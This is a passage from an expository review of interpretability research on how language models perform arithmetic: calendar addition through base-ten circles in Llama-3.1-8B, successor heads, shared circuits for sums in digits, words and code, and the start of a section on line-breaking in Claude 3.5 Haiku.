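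This account predicts that errors cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number, which Wen and colleagues found. It would also explain why Gemma and Mistral do better than chance when the tens digits add up to 9. In that case, the carry potential is 0.91 if the units add up to 1 and 0.98 if they add up to 8, so the first is further from the threshold. Under the one-digit rule, the models would have to guess whether to carry in both cases. The combination of a noisy size estimate and an accurate sum for the current column also resembles the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the models and tasks differ. Wen and colleagues could often read the correct digit from Qwen3-4B's activations even when it wrote the wrong one, and they used this to correct some of its errors.

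It is still unclear whether these models carry poorly because of how they learned arithmetic or because of how they write text in general. Baeumel and colleagues leave open the possibility that the short lookahead also affects ordinary language. If so, the weakness in addition would come from a more general routine, and carrying errors of this kind would be evidence that addition reuses it. The small network that learned only modular addition can't settle the question, because it writes its answer as one token and never needs to carry. A network trained only on long sums, writing its answers one digit at a time from the left, would be a fairer comparison.

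## Adding months, weekdays and hours with ordinary addition

Calendar questions are a better test than carrying errors of whether a model reuses ordinary addition for other tasks. To find the month six months after August, a model could use a method specific to months, or it could add 6 and 8 and then work out which month is number 14. The two methods produce different intermediate results, so researchers can look for those results inside the model.

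In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers that Meta released in 2024, on adding months, weekdays and hours on the 24-hour clock. They used every starting point and every offset up to two full cycles. They found that the model adds the starting point and the offset in base ten, then converts the result.

### The circle that suggests a rotation

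Earlier work gave good reason to expect that models would use a method specific to months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent weekdays and months as points on a circle, in calendar order. On a circle of twelve months, each month takes up 30°, so August is at 240°. Adding six months adds 180° and gives 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or February. This would be the Clock algorithm, wrapping around at 12. Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models compute with them.

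Llama-3.1-8B has the circle too, but not where the model would need it to add by rotation. Feucht and colleagues found it at the token for the starting month, in layer after layer. They could not reliably detect a circle for the answer at the question's last token, where the model produces its answer, until layers 22 to 25, although the answer begins to emerge at layer 18. The earlier interventions may still be sound, because if the circle records the starting month, changing it will change the answer whatever method the model uses to add.

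Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, give another reason not to infer too much from the circular shape. They moved the activation for a weekday gradually around its circle at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly between days, so the circle works more like seven separate states than a continuous dial. The gaps between days don't represent times of day either. Naming a clock time shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. These results don't rule out rotation, because a model could still rotate in whole-day steps among the seven states.

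### Six plus eight on four circles

At layer 18, the important circles have other periods. Feucht and colleagues trained probes (simple readouts of the model's activations) on plain sums such as "6 + 8 =". The probes recovered the sum's position on circles of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes again showed base-ten circles when applied to calendar questions.

For six months after August, the angles on the four smallest circles add up as follows.

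| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Angle of the sum | Sums up to 36 at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | all even numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29, 34 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504° − 360° = 144° | 4, 14, 24, 34 |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14, 34 |

The largest sum in the months task is 36, for 24 months after December, so these circles leave only 14 and 34 as possible sums. The circle of period 50 separates the two, with 14 at about 101° and 34 at about 245°. The model then has to convert 14 into February. On a circle of period 12, 2 and 14 would be the same point, so the model would not need this step.

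The circles of period 2 and 5 seem to prevent near misses, even though the circle of period 10 already determines the positions on both. Switching off the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours. For a sum of 14, which is February, those would be January and March.

### Where the two numbers become one

Feucht and colleagues used *distributed alignment search* to find the layer that does the adding. This automatic procedure looks for a few directions in the residual stream that hold one piece of information, such as the starting month. It adjusts the directions until copying the activation along them from one question to another changes the answer as if only that piece had changed. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December. The search used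 at most 8 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and plain sums.

Just before the MLP block of layer 18, copying either the starting point or the offset worked for 93 to 99% of unseen pairs of calendar questions. Just after that block, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. Copying the answer instead now worked 85% of the time for months, 98% for weekdays and 94% for hours. A major part of combining the two numbers therefore happens in this one block.

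Plain sums fit the pattern less well. Their answer also appeared after layer 18, but before that the search could isolate the two inputs only 62 to 64% of the time, so the model may hold them in a more mixed form. The researchers ran the search separately for each task, and only on questions the model answered correctly. Finding the same layer each time is only weak evidence of a shared adder, as is any overlap between whole blocks.

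### Exchanging activations between sums and months

To test for a shared adder more directly, Feucht and colleagues copied activations from "6 + 8 =" into unrelated questions about months, changing only the directions that the search had found for the answers. If the model represents the answer as a number at this point, it should convert 14 to February. At layer 18, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each of the three calendar tasks. For months, the rate was close to the model's ordinary accuracy.

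They then patched in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a plain sum, which should make the model answer 14. Patches from month questions produced the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high. The patch never raised the probability of a month's name. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although March is the right answer to both. This is probably the best evidence against rotation, because a mechanism that rotated around a circle of twelve months would not produce a 15.

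A further test used the probes to edit the model's activations. For "four months after March" the sum is 7, so moving the activation to the positions for 6 on the base-ten circles should change the answer from July to June. These edits worked on average in all three calendar tasks, even though the probes were trained only on plain sums. *Algorithms in a real LLM* reports an independent reproduction in which the model gave the intended answer 60% of the time for plain sums (chance was 4%), 55% for weekdays and 65% for months.

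However, Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius. Even then, steering worked well for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary for general readers, therefore describes the researchers' account as compelling but incomplete. The steering shows that later layers respond to these circles, but it doesn't rule out that they also respond to other things.

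### Twenty-eight neurons

The adder depends on very few neurons. Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output in layer 18 falls within the directions that hold the sum. For plain sums, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block, passed a threshold the researchers chose by eye. Sixteen neurons passed for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28 except one neuron in the hours task.

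The researchers then switched off either the 28 neurons or all the other neurons in that block. The calendar figures below are for offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons off | Only the 28 left on in the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

Removing these 28 neurons did far more harm than removing the other 99.8% of the block, so the general effect of ablation can't explain all the damage in the middle column. For plain sums, most of the additional errors in the last column occurred when both numbers were large, which suggests the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

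Each neuron fires periodically as the sum increases, and writes to the circle with the same period. Neurons in Llama multiply two readings of the residual stream. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends mainly on the starting point and another that depends mainly on the offset. In one neuron of period 5, the first reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, such as 15:00. The second responds to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, such as six or eleven hours. The neuron adds an arrow with a fixed direction to its circle, scaled by the product of the two readings. The arrows from all the neurons of period 5 add up to one that points roughly to the right position for the sum.

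This partly shows the step that nobody had isolated in GPT-J, because these neurons can supply the products that the Clock algorithm needs. But a neuron that responds to a particular pair of remainders also looks like one entry in a small addition table. The two descriptions are hard to tell apart because the circle has only five positions.

The adder seems to have formed mainly for numbers and then been reused for the calendar tasks, although the study examined a finished model and could not observe the order. The calendar tasks work in base ten and use some of the same neurons as plain sums, with almost none of their own. The two neurons with the longest period, 100, matter only for plain sums. Reuse is least surprising for hours, because the 24-hour clock is written in numerals. Goodfire attributes the reuse to the limited number of parameters available during training, which favours sharing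 them among related tasks.

### Errors past the end of the cycle

Finding the month four months after November is much harder for the model than finding the month four months after January. It would be no harder if the model rotated around a circle of months. The table gives the model's accuracy by the sum of the two numbers, counting January and Monday as 1 and midnight as 0. For months, the first cycle covers sums up to 12, the second covers 13 to 24, and the third covers 25 to 36.

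| Task | First cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle | All sums past the first cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% | 60.6% |

The errors are what one would expect from a model that reuses its circuit for ordinary addition and then has to convert the sum to a month. A sum of 5 corresponds directly to May, but 17 and 29 also correspond to May, and converting them requires subtracting 12 or 24, which ordinary addition never does.

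Feucht and colleagues tested whether the model's wrong answers to month questions came from the addition or from converting the sum to a month. For example, the model fails on "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 and the answer is June. When they copied activations from questions the model had answered wrongly into plain sums, it gave the original question's correct sum 63% of the time, so it had often added correctly and still named the wrong month. In the other 37% of cases, either the model had added wrongly or the patch had failed to carry the sum across. The patches from plain sums into month questions also suggest that the conversion was at fault. They succeeded less often as the sum grew, and the errors were much like those on ordinary month questions, even though the number came from a plain sum.

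A follow-up makes it harder to attribute the errors to the conversion alone. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) extended the months task to sums as large as 96, and Llama-3.1-8B answered only 36.3% of 1,074 questions correctly. They then gave the model a little extra training on sums up to 24, changing the MLP block of one layer at a time. A small change to almost any layer up to about layer 14 raised accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, which were not in this training, from 27.8% to between 95 and 100%. Changing a later layer barely helped.

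Todd and colleagues found the result surprising because, if the only fault were in a conversion after layer 18, the later layers would be the natural place to repair it. But the result doesn't refute the earlier explanation, since a change in an early layer could put the number into a form that is easier to convert later.

The extra training also sharpened the base-ten circles, but blurred circles seem to have caused few of the original model's errors. When Todd and colleagues copied only the sharpened circles for the starting month and the offset into the original model, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. Much of what the original model lacked therefore lies outside those circles.

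Even so, the circles were useful for training. In another experiment, Todd and colleagues trained the model only to move the starting month and the offset closer to their ideal positions on the base-ten circles, never on the right answers. Accuracy over all sums up to 96 rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from the best ordinary training on correct answers. The same procedure with randomly chosen planes instead of the circles reduced accuracy to 28.4%. Pushing the model towards cleaner inputs for its adder seems to also change something else that its accuracy depends on, which nobody has yet identified.

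### Answers that are 100 too high

Patching from "six months after August" into a plain sum raised the probability of 114 as well as the expected 14, and for some questions the model answered with the larger number. Feucht and colleagues saw the same with weekdays and hours. They suggest that the model never represents the hundreds when it works with calendars, because the sums are always small.

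The arithmetic of the circles fits this suggestion. The numbers 14 and 114 differ by 100, which is a whole number of turns on circles of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, so they occupy the same position on all six. To tell them apart, the model needs some other indication of size, such as the straight-line part of the number helix. It doesn't need this for calendar questions, since no month or hour in any of the tasks corresponds to 114. But when the patch supplies a number without its hundreds for a plain sum, the model has to get the hundreds from elsewhere or guess.

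### Explicit remainders and the numbering of weekdays

The model can answer questions about months, but it did poorly when Feucht and colleagues asked it to calculate remainders directly. They used questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?", where "mod k" means the remainder after division by k. It failed often for most values of k, including 7, 12 and 24. Even when they restricted the sums to the range of the calendar questions, it did worse than on those questions, although the underlying calculation was the same.

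This suggests that the model may get from 14 to February using learned associations between particular sums and months, rather than a general remainder operation that works on any number. That would also explain why accuracy falls with each additional cycle, since text rarely mentions which month comes 25 months after another. Neither study examined the step closely enough to confirm this.

Weekdays pose an extra problem because people disagree about which day comes first. When the researchers patched from weekdays into plain sums, the answers were consistently 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were number 5. Steering gave the most consistent results when they counted Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They say they can't explain how the model numbers the days. Since they chose both numberings after seeing results, the patching and steering experiments are weaker evidence for weekdays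 than for months. Ablating the 28 neurons, which requires no assumption about numbering, roughly halved the model's accuracy on weekdays.

### One model and three cycles

All of this detailed evidence comes from one model. Other models can answer such questions with varying success. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model answered 86% of simple weekday questions correctly, a Qwen model 77% and a Mistral model 59%. We can't tell from these accuracies how the models compute their answers, and researchers may still find a model that rotates around a circle of months.

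The questions in *Arithmetic in the Wild* also cover only part of what people ask about calendars. They all count forwards from a given point, so they don't include what month came four months before July, or how many months separate July from September. The model also doesn't use its adder equally well on every question that calls for it. On month questions within one cycle, it got 81% right in the standard wording, but only 19% when asked when a pregnant woman would give birth.

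### Successor heads

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) had earlier examined a simpler case in more models. It described attention heads that advance a token to the next one in its sequence, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday", "January" to "February" or "1" to "2". The researchers counted a head as a successor head if it favoured the right successor over every other member of the sequence for more than half of the numbers, days, months and letters tested. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

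A close study of one head in Pythia-1.4B found that its input represents a token's position in its sequence separately from the kind of sequence. Combining the position part of the Roman numeral "III" with the sequence part of "January" gave "March". In informal tests, the position part of "triangle" gave 3 and that of "week" gave 7.

The positions also have a base-ten component. The tokens "2", "32", "February" and "twelve" share a feature for a last digit of 2. A probe trained only on numerals to read the last digit gave the correct digit for 94 of 102 other tokens, including days, months and letters. So it was partly known before 2026 that a language model treats August as an 8. The work on Llama-3.1-8B also found a mechanism that can advance a month by any number of steps, and evidence that the same mechanism adds plain numbers.

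Gould and colleagues changed the head's output by swapping one last-digit feature for another. Replacing the 5 in "fifth" with a 7 made "eighth" the top output. When the new digit was larger than the old one, these swaps worked 89% of the time for numbers from 20 to 29 and 53% of the time for months. Swaps to a smaller digit often failed because the head is biased towards later members of a sequence. For example, trying to lower the last digit of 35 to 3 made 43 the top output. As with the answers that are 100 too high, the last digit is right and the size is wrong, but here the cause is the head's bias. Weekdays were difficult, as they were in Llama-3.1-8B, and the digit features could not steer them at all.

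The head also helps with predictions that involve no counting. Gould and colleagues collected passages of ordinary text in which it contributed more to the correct next token than any other head. It supplied a successor in 43% of these passages and a later member of a sequence in another 19%, and it helped complete an acronym in 24%. They saw no sudden change during training that would mark when successor heads form, so it remains unknown whether the head learned to advance numbers before months, or to complete acronyms before either.

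## The same sum in digits, in words and in code

Llama-3.1-8B uses the same adder for plain sums and for calculations with months. One would expect at least as much sharing between "44 + 22", "forty-four plus twenty-two" and a line of Python that prints the same sum, because only the notation differs. Language models often do far worse when a sum is written in words than in digits, and researchers have used this gap to ask whether the different notations lead to the same circuit, and what goes wrong when they don't.

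### Accuracy when only the notation changes

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They tested 13 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The 2,000 problems involved adding or subtracting two or three numbers, each with two or three digits, and half required a carry. The researchers gave each model every problem in digits, English, Spanish and Italian, after one solved example in the same format. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. This order held for every model, apart from ties between languages.

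Kisako and colleagues found a smaller gap between digits and English words. Llama-3.1-8B got 96.0% right in digits and 85.2% in words, while Qwen3-1.7B got 82.2% in digits and 45.4% in words. Their expressions had three terms and sometimes included multiplication, but no number was above 50. They also checked only the first token of each answer, so a model could get credit for "twenty" when the answer was "twenty-seven".

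The trouble seems to come from the number words rather than the sentence around them. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) kept the numbers in digits and varied the rest of the prompt. Llama-3-8B scored lowest on bare sums, getting 96.2% right. It got 100% right when the prompt began "The sum of", 99.8% in a short story about cookies and 99.9% in Python.

Unfamiliar digits cause similar trouble in larger commercial models. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B 336 calculations in ordinary digits and in 20 other scripts. Accuracy fell by about 66 to 87% on average in the other scripts. But when asked only to convert a number into ordinary digits, three of the models succeeded about 90% of the time and Llama 77%. Naming the script in the prompt didn't help with the calculations, but listing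 the ordinary equivalent of each digit helped considerably. This suggests that the models could often read the numerals and could add, but did not reliably combine the two steps.

Among formats with ordinary digits, the models did worst when a comma marked the decimals and points separated the thousands, as in much of Europe. Reddy and colleagues note that in training text, groups of digits separated by points are often internet addresses rather than quantities. They did not look inside the models, so they can't tell whether the models used the usual circuit for the unfamiliar formats.

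### How far the digit circuit carries over

De Varda and colleagues paired each problem with a version that swaps plus and minus, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They then used attribution patching to look for the neurons responsible for the difference between the two answers.

Researchers usually tell the method which answer is right. In Italian, where most answers are wrong, that would pick out neurons that could have produced the right answer instead of those that produced the actual one. De Varda and colleagues therefore used whatever the model had answered. Suppose it answers 68 to the Italian version of 44 + 22, and 22 to the Italian version of 44 − 22. For any prompt z, its preference for the first answer is

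m(z) = log P(68 | z) − log P(22 | z)

They rescaled this preference to a score M, which is 1 on the plus prompt and 0 on the minus prompt. Each neuron's attribution is then

(activation on the plus prompt − activation on the minus prompt) × gradient of M

A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two prompts and this difference affects the answer.

De Varda and colleagues defined the digit circuit as the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest average attribution on problems in digits, and they found a circuit for each language in the same way. The Jaccard overlap with the digit circuit averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Because the circuits are the same size, an index of 0.145 means that two circuits share about a quarter of their neurons, and 0.069 means about an eighth. Two random selections of 1% would share only 1% of their neurons, so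 the overlap is well above chance, but most of the neurons in each pair of circuits are different.

English had the highest overlap in every model, as well as the highest accuracy. This alone is weak evidence, since the amount of training text also differs between English and the other two languages. Comparing models is more informative. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, though the Italian result was not statistically significant. There were only 13 models, and some of the correlation could arise because better models both share more neurons and calculate more accurately.

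### Predicting which sums a model gets wrong

Comparing sums within a single model avoids that problem. For each sum written in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the attributions of the neurons in the digit circuit. This total, which they call the sum's *loading*, estimates how much the digit circuit contributed to the answer. Correct answers had higher loadings than incorrect ones in every combination of model and language with at least 30 correct answers. The relationship was significant in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlation in English was 0.38, so loading helps predict whether a model will answer correctly but is far from reliable for any one sum.

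Attribution only estimates the effect of patching, so the researchers repeated the test with activation patching itself. They ran the model on the minus version of each problem but set the neurons in the digit circuit to their values from the plus version. The more this restored the original preference on a sum, the more likely the model was to have answered it correctly. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and much stronger than for random neurons from the same layers.

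Low loading predicts failure more reliably than high loading predicts success. Accuracy was close to zero when the digit circuit contributed little and rose when it contributed more, but many answers were still wrong. If, to use invented figures, a model got 2% of low-loading sums and 50% of high-loading sums right, predicting failure for every low-loading sum would be correct 98% of the time. For high-loading sums, no prediction based on loading alone would be expected to be correct more than half the time.

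We would expect this if the digit circuit were necessary for the sum but not sufficient. A model that misread the Italian for 86 as 68 could add correctly and still give a wrong answer. A model could also find the right sum and then write the wrong word. The method measures neurons only at the last position of the prompt, so it would not directly detect a misreading at an earlier position.

Part of the asymmetry is unsurprising, because most answers in words are wrong anyway. In Italian, predicting failure every time would be right about 93% of the time for the median model. The near-zero accuracy at low loading is more informative in English, where the median model solves over a third of the problems.

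De Varda and colleagues also tested whether loading adds anything to simpler predictors, but only in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained two probes on the model's activations during digit problems to predict whether it would answer correctly. They also measured the average probability of the answer it gave and the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is higher when the probability is spread over many tokens. In English, loading accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness and entropy for 11.9%. Entropy was clearly better in Spanish, at 20.4% against 5.3%, and in Italian, at 11.1% against 6.0%. Loading did at least as well as either probe in all three languages, although it involved no training on right and wrong answers.

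Entropy is therefore the better measure to start with if the only question is whether to trust an answer, and it is also simpler to compute. Loading still improved the prediction when the other measures were included, and it can indicate where the failure occurs, because low loading suggests that the calculation never properly reached the digit circuit. High entropy shows only that the model is unsure.

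It is less clear whether the models first learn to add in digits and then reuse that mechanism for words. In Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues balanced the samples so that 80% of the answers in each format were correct, and then tried every format's circuit as the reference. The digit circuit predicted accuracy in words with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38, and the circuits for words predicted accuracy in digits with correlations of 0.26 to 0.28. This is good evidence of a shared mechanism but little evidence of which use came first. Sums are presumably much more common in digits than in Italian words, so digits are the more likely origin, but nobody followed these circuits through training.

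### Repairing a failed sum with activations from another format

If a sum fails because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, putting them in the right state should repair it. Researchers have tried this in three Llama-3 models with bare sums, Python code and word problems, all written with digits. For each format, they identified the important neurons from problems that the model had solved, and kept those common to all three formats. They then took bare sums that the model had got wrong but had solved in Python or as a word problem, and copied the activations of these neurons from the solved version into the bare sum.

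Copying about 50 selected neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none. The researchers concluded that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from the use of a separate one.

The patch may carry the answer across. The two problems have the same right answer, so a model could repeat what it received without doing the arithmetic itself. The comparison with random neurons shows that an arbitrary disturbance doesn't help, but it doesn't rule out copying, because neurons that held a finished answer would also do much better than random ones.

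In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) patched activations in GPT-J between questions with different numbers. Some pairs of questions had different answers, and others had the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that carries the inputs should have an effect in both cases, but patching one that carries the result should have an effect only when the answers differ.

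The MLP blocks in the second half of the network behaved as if they carried the result at the last position of the prompt. They accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLP blocks, measured on a logarithmic scale, when the answers differed, but only 4.4% when the answers were the same. When the numbers were written in words, the corresponding shares were 27.8% and 4.5%. The repairs in the Llama-3 models also targeted late MLP neurons at the last position. The researchers matched partial rules to the shared addition neurons in Llama-3-8B, and more than three times as many of these rules were about the result as about the inputs.

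So the objection is probably right about much of what the patch does. Even so, the later layers evidently read these neurons in much the same way in both formats, because otherwise an answer computed in Python would not repair a bare sum. It doesn't follow that the failed sum had used the right circuit and merely left it in the wrong state. Supplying the answer would also repair the sum if the inputs had reached the adder garbled, or if the model had relied on other neurons.

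These repairs also concern a different kind of failure from the one in de Varda and colleagues' experiments. The failed problems were bare sums in digits, the format de Varda and colleagues' models handled best. In the Llama-3 experiments, the strongest format was often code. Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% of multiplications in Python, 75.4% as bare expressions and 65.3% as word problems. None of these results shows that activations from a sum in digits would repair the same sum in Italian.

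### Word problems and Python enter by another route

A result from Mamidanna and colleagues seems to contradict the idea of a shared circuit. They restricted communication between tokens in Llama-3-8B to the minimum it needed to add three numbers. For the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's activation with its average over many other sums containing that token, so that no number carried information about the others. In the next two layers, the last token could receive information from the earlier ones. After that, the rest of the calculation had to happen at the last token alone.

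The cut-down model solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that the full model got right. It also did very well on two-number sums in plain English, such as "The sum of 4 and 2 is". But it solved only 0.5% of the additions in the story about cookies and 0.1% of those in Python, although the full model solved nearly all of them.

These failures could occur even if the model has only one adder. In the Python prompts, the program stores the two numbers as a and b and then prints a + b, so the model has to connect each letter to its value. In the story, the model has to work out that it should add Jane's cookies to John's. Both steps probably require information to move between earlier tokens, which the cut-down model prevents. This resembles the toy model of Ann's age, where two tasks used the same adder but the numbers reached it by different routes.

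Other evidence also suggests that the formats reach a shared calculation by different routes. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models first represent the expression a word problem calls for, then compute it within the same forward pass. When the models couldn't write out their steps, they failed mostly at computing the expression and much less at finding it. In each Llama-3 model in the repair experiment, the answer first became readable at the same layer in all three formats (layer 19 in Llama-3-8B).

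### Arithmetic circuits and grammar circuits

If the same arithmetic circuit handles both digits and words, it might be part of what the model uses to process language in general. Arithmetic expressions have a nested structure, as sentences do, so a model might use its grammar to group 3 × 4 together in 2 + 3 × 4. Kisako and colleagues tested this by comparing circuits for arithmetic with circuits for tasks such as choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject.

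They first confirmed that arithmetic circuits largely carry over between digits and English words. In Llama-3.1-8B, the digit circuit had a faithfulness of 0.48 on sums in words, compared with 0.51 for the word circuit. On sums in digits, the word circuit scored 0.52 and the digit circuit 0.58. The three Qwen3 models gave similar results. Gemma-2-2B was less even, with its word circuit doing only 63% as well on digits as its digit circuit.

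The digit circuit was almost no use for grammar. In Qwen3-8B it scored −0.01 on matching verbs to subjects, where the grammar circuit scored 1.13. (Scores can exceed 1 when a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the intact model does.) Transfer from grammar to arithmetic was larger. The same grammar circuit scored 0.24 on sums in digits, 40% of the digit circuit's score. The proportion was also about 40% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 5% in Gemma-2-2B.

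Kisako and colleagues describe the arithmetic and grammar circuits as largely separate. That is fair for the transfer from arithmetic to grammar, but in some models the grammar circuits clearly contain something that helps with arithmetic. This may not be specific to grammar. Li and Subramani found that circuits for unrelated tasks often share general-purpose components, which could help with almost any task.

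A more specific test checked whether models parse arithmetic expressions and sentences with the same circuit. One task asked which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 × 5 to calculate first. The other asked for the head word of the smallest phrase in a sentence such as "many students study". In Qwen3-8B, the sentence circuit scored 0.69 on the sentence task and the expression circuit scored 0.14. On the expression task, the expression circuit scored 0.57 and the sentence circuit scored 0.18. The expression circuit also contributed little to calculating the answer. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may not parse an expression step by step before computing it, which would remove the main reason to expect arithmetic to reuse the circuits for grammar.

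In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues found a cleaner separation in larger models. Several of them also worked with de Varda. They studied six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks, including arithmetic in symbols, arithmetic in words and predicting the output of short Python programs. For each task they took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution. The overlap index averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Arithmetic in words grouped with the other formal tasks rather than with language.

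When Han and colleagues disrupted the few neurons for one language task, accuracy fell by 20.4 percentage points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 in the other domains. Disrupting the neurons for a formal task lowered accuracy by 32.0 points on other formal tasks and by 3.0 elsewhere. The language neurons are evidently not necessary for arithmetic. This is compatible with the partial transfer that Kisako and colleagues measured when they kept a grammar circuit and removed the rest of the model, because a circuit can contribute to a sum without being necessary for it.

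A model must use some language processing to do arithmetic in words, if only to recognise "forty-four" as a number. But Han and colleagues measured neurons only at the last position of the prompt, so their method is poorly suited to finding neurons that process the number words. The evidence counts against the idea that the calculation itself uses grammar circuits, but other steps between the words and the answer may still use them.

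### Why the amount of sharing looks so different

Estimates of how much digits and words share depend on what the researchers compared. The table shows three of them.

| Source | Numbers in the problems | What the researchers compared | Sharing between digits and English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | 1 to 20 | Top 10% of the output dimensions of one MLP block | 50% in common; chance is about 10% |
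| De Varda and colleagues | Two or three digits | Top 1% of MLP neurons in the whole model | About 25% in common; chance is about 1% |
| Kisako and colleagues | 0 to 50 | Top 2.5% of connections between components | In four of five models, each circuit did 88 to 102% as well as the other format's own |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of unit, since neurons usually show less sharing than the larger components that contain them. The last row also uses a different measure, whether one circuit can perform the other's task, which is possible even if most of their connections differ.

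The size of the numbers probably matters too. A model may have seen "seven plus five" in words many times, but "three hundred and sixty-eight plus two hundred and forty-seven" hardly ever. Large numbers written in words also use more tokens, and the model has to assemble each number before it can add. With numbers up to 50, models could often add in words, and their circuits were similar. De Varda and colleagues used larger numbers, and their models usually failed.

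The most important difference may be whether the researchers included problems that the models got wrong. In the repair experiment, the researchers identified the shared neurons using only problems that the models had solved. Han and colleagues also kept only problems that a model answered correctly in both versions. De Varda and colleagues kept the wrong answers, which had lower loadings on the digit circuit. Selecting correct answers would therefore tend to make the formats look more alike.

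Some of the difference between the circuits may come from writing the answer rather than from adding. A model probably answers "Forty-four plus twenty-two equals" in words, usually starting with a token such as "sixty", while Llama-3 can write 66 as one token. The neurons at the last position prepare the answer's first token. A story about cookies keeps the digits but changes how the model finds the two numbers, so it could change the route from the input to the adder without changing the adder or the output.

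On this reading, the three sets of results are compatible. Models have arithmetic neurons that work across notations, and they tend to use them when they answer correctly. Unfamiliar number words often fail to activate these neurons, and sometimes the answer is wrong even when they are active. A direct test would patch the two inputs, but not the result, from a sum in digits into the same sum in Italian. If the model then added correctly, the fault would be in how it reads the number words or passes them to the adder. If it still failed, the fault would be in the adder or in how the model writes the answer.

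## Tracking length to break lines and end sentences

Unlike the sums examined so far, breaking lines at a fixed width requires a model to work with numbers that the text never states. Old emails, source code and court rulings often keep each line within a set number of characters, and a model trained on them learns to predict where each line will end. People can see when a line is nearly full, but a model receives only a sequence of tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths.

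In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model gave line breaks a high probability in the right places, whatever the width.

Their main example has a limit of 50 characters per line. The two complete lines have 49 and 47 characters, and the third has just reached the word "called".

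| Text so far | element | with | atomic | number | 13, | also | called |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, with the space before | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Running count | 7 | 12 | 19 | 26 | 30 | 35 | 42 |

Eight characters remain on the line. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs nine with its space, so the model predicts a line break. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which needs only four characters, and the model writes it on the same line.

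The two complete lines don't fully determine the limit. The first has 49 characters, and adding the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. At 52, "aluminum" and its full stop would just fit. A line break is therefore likely but not certain, and the model gave it a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how well the model combines such clues from earlier lines.

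### A curve for the count

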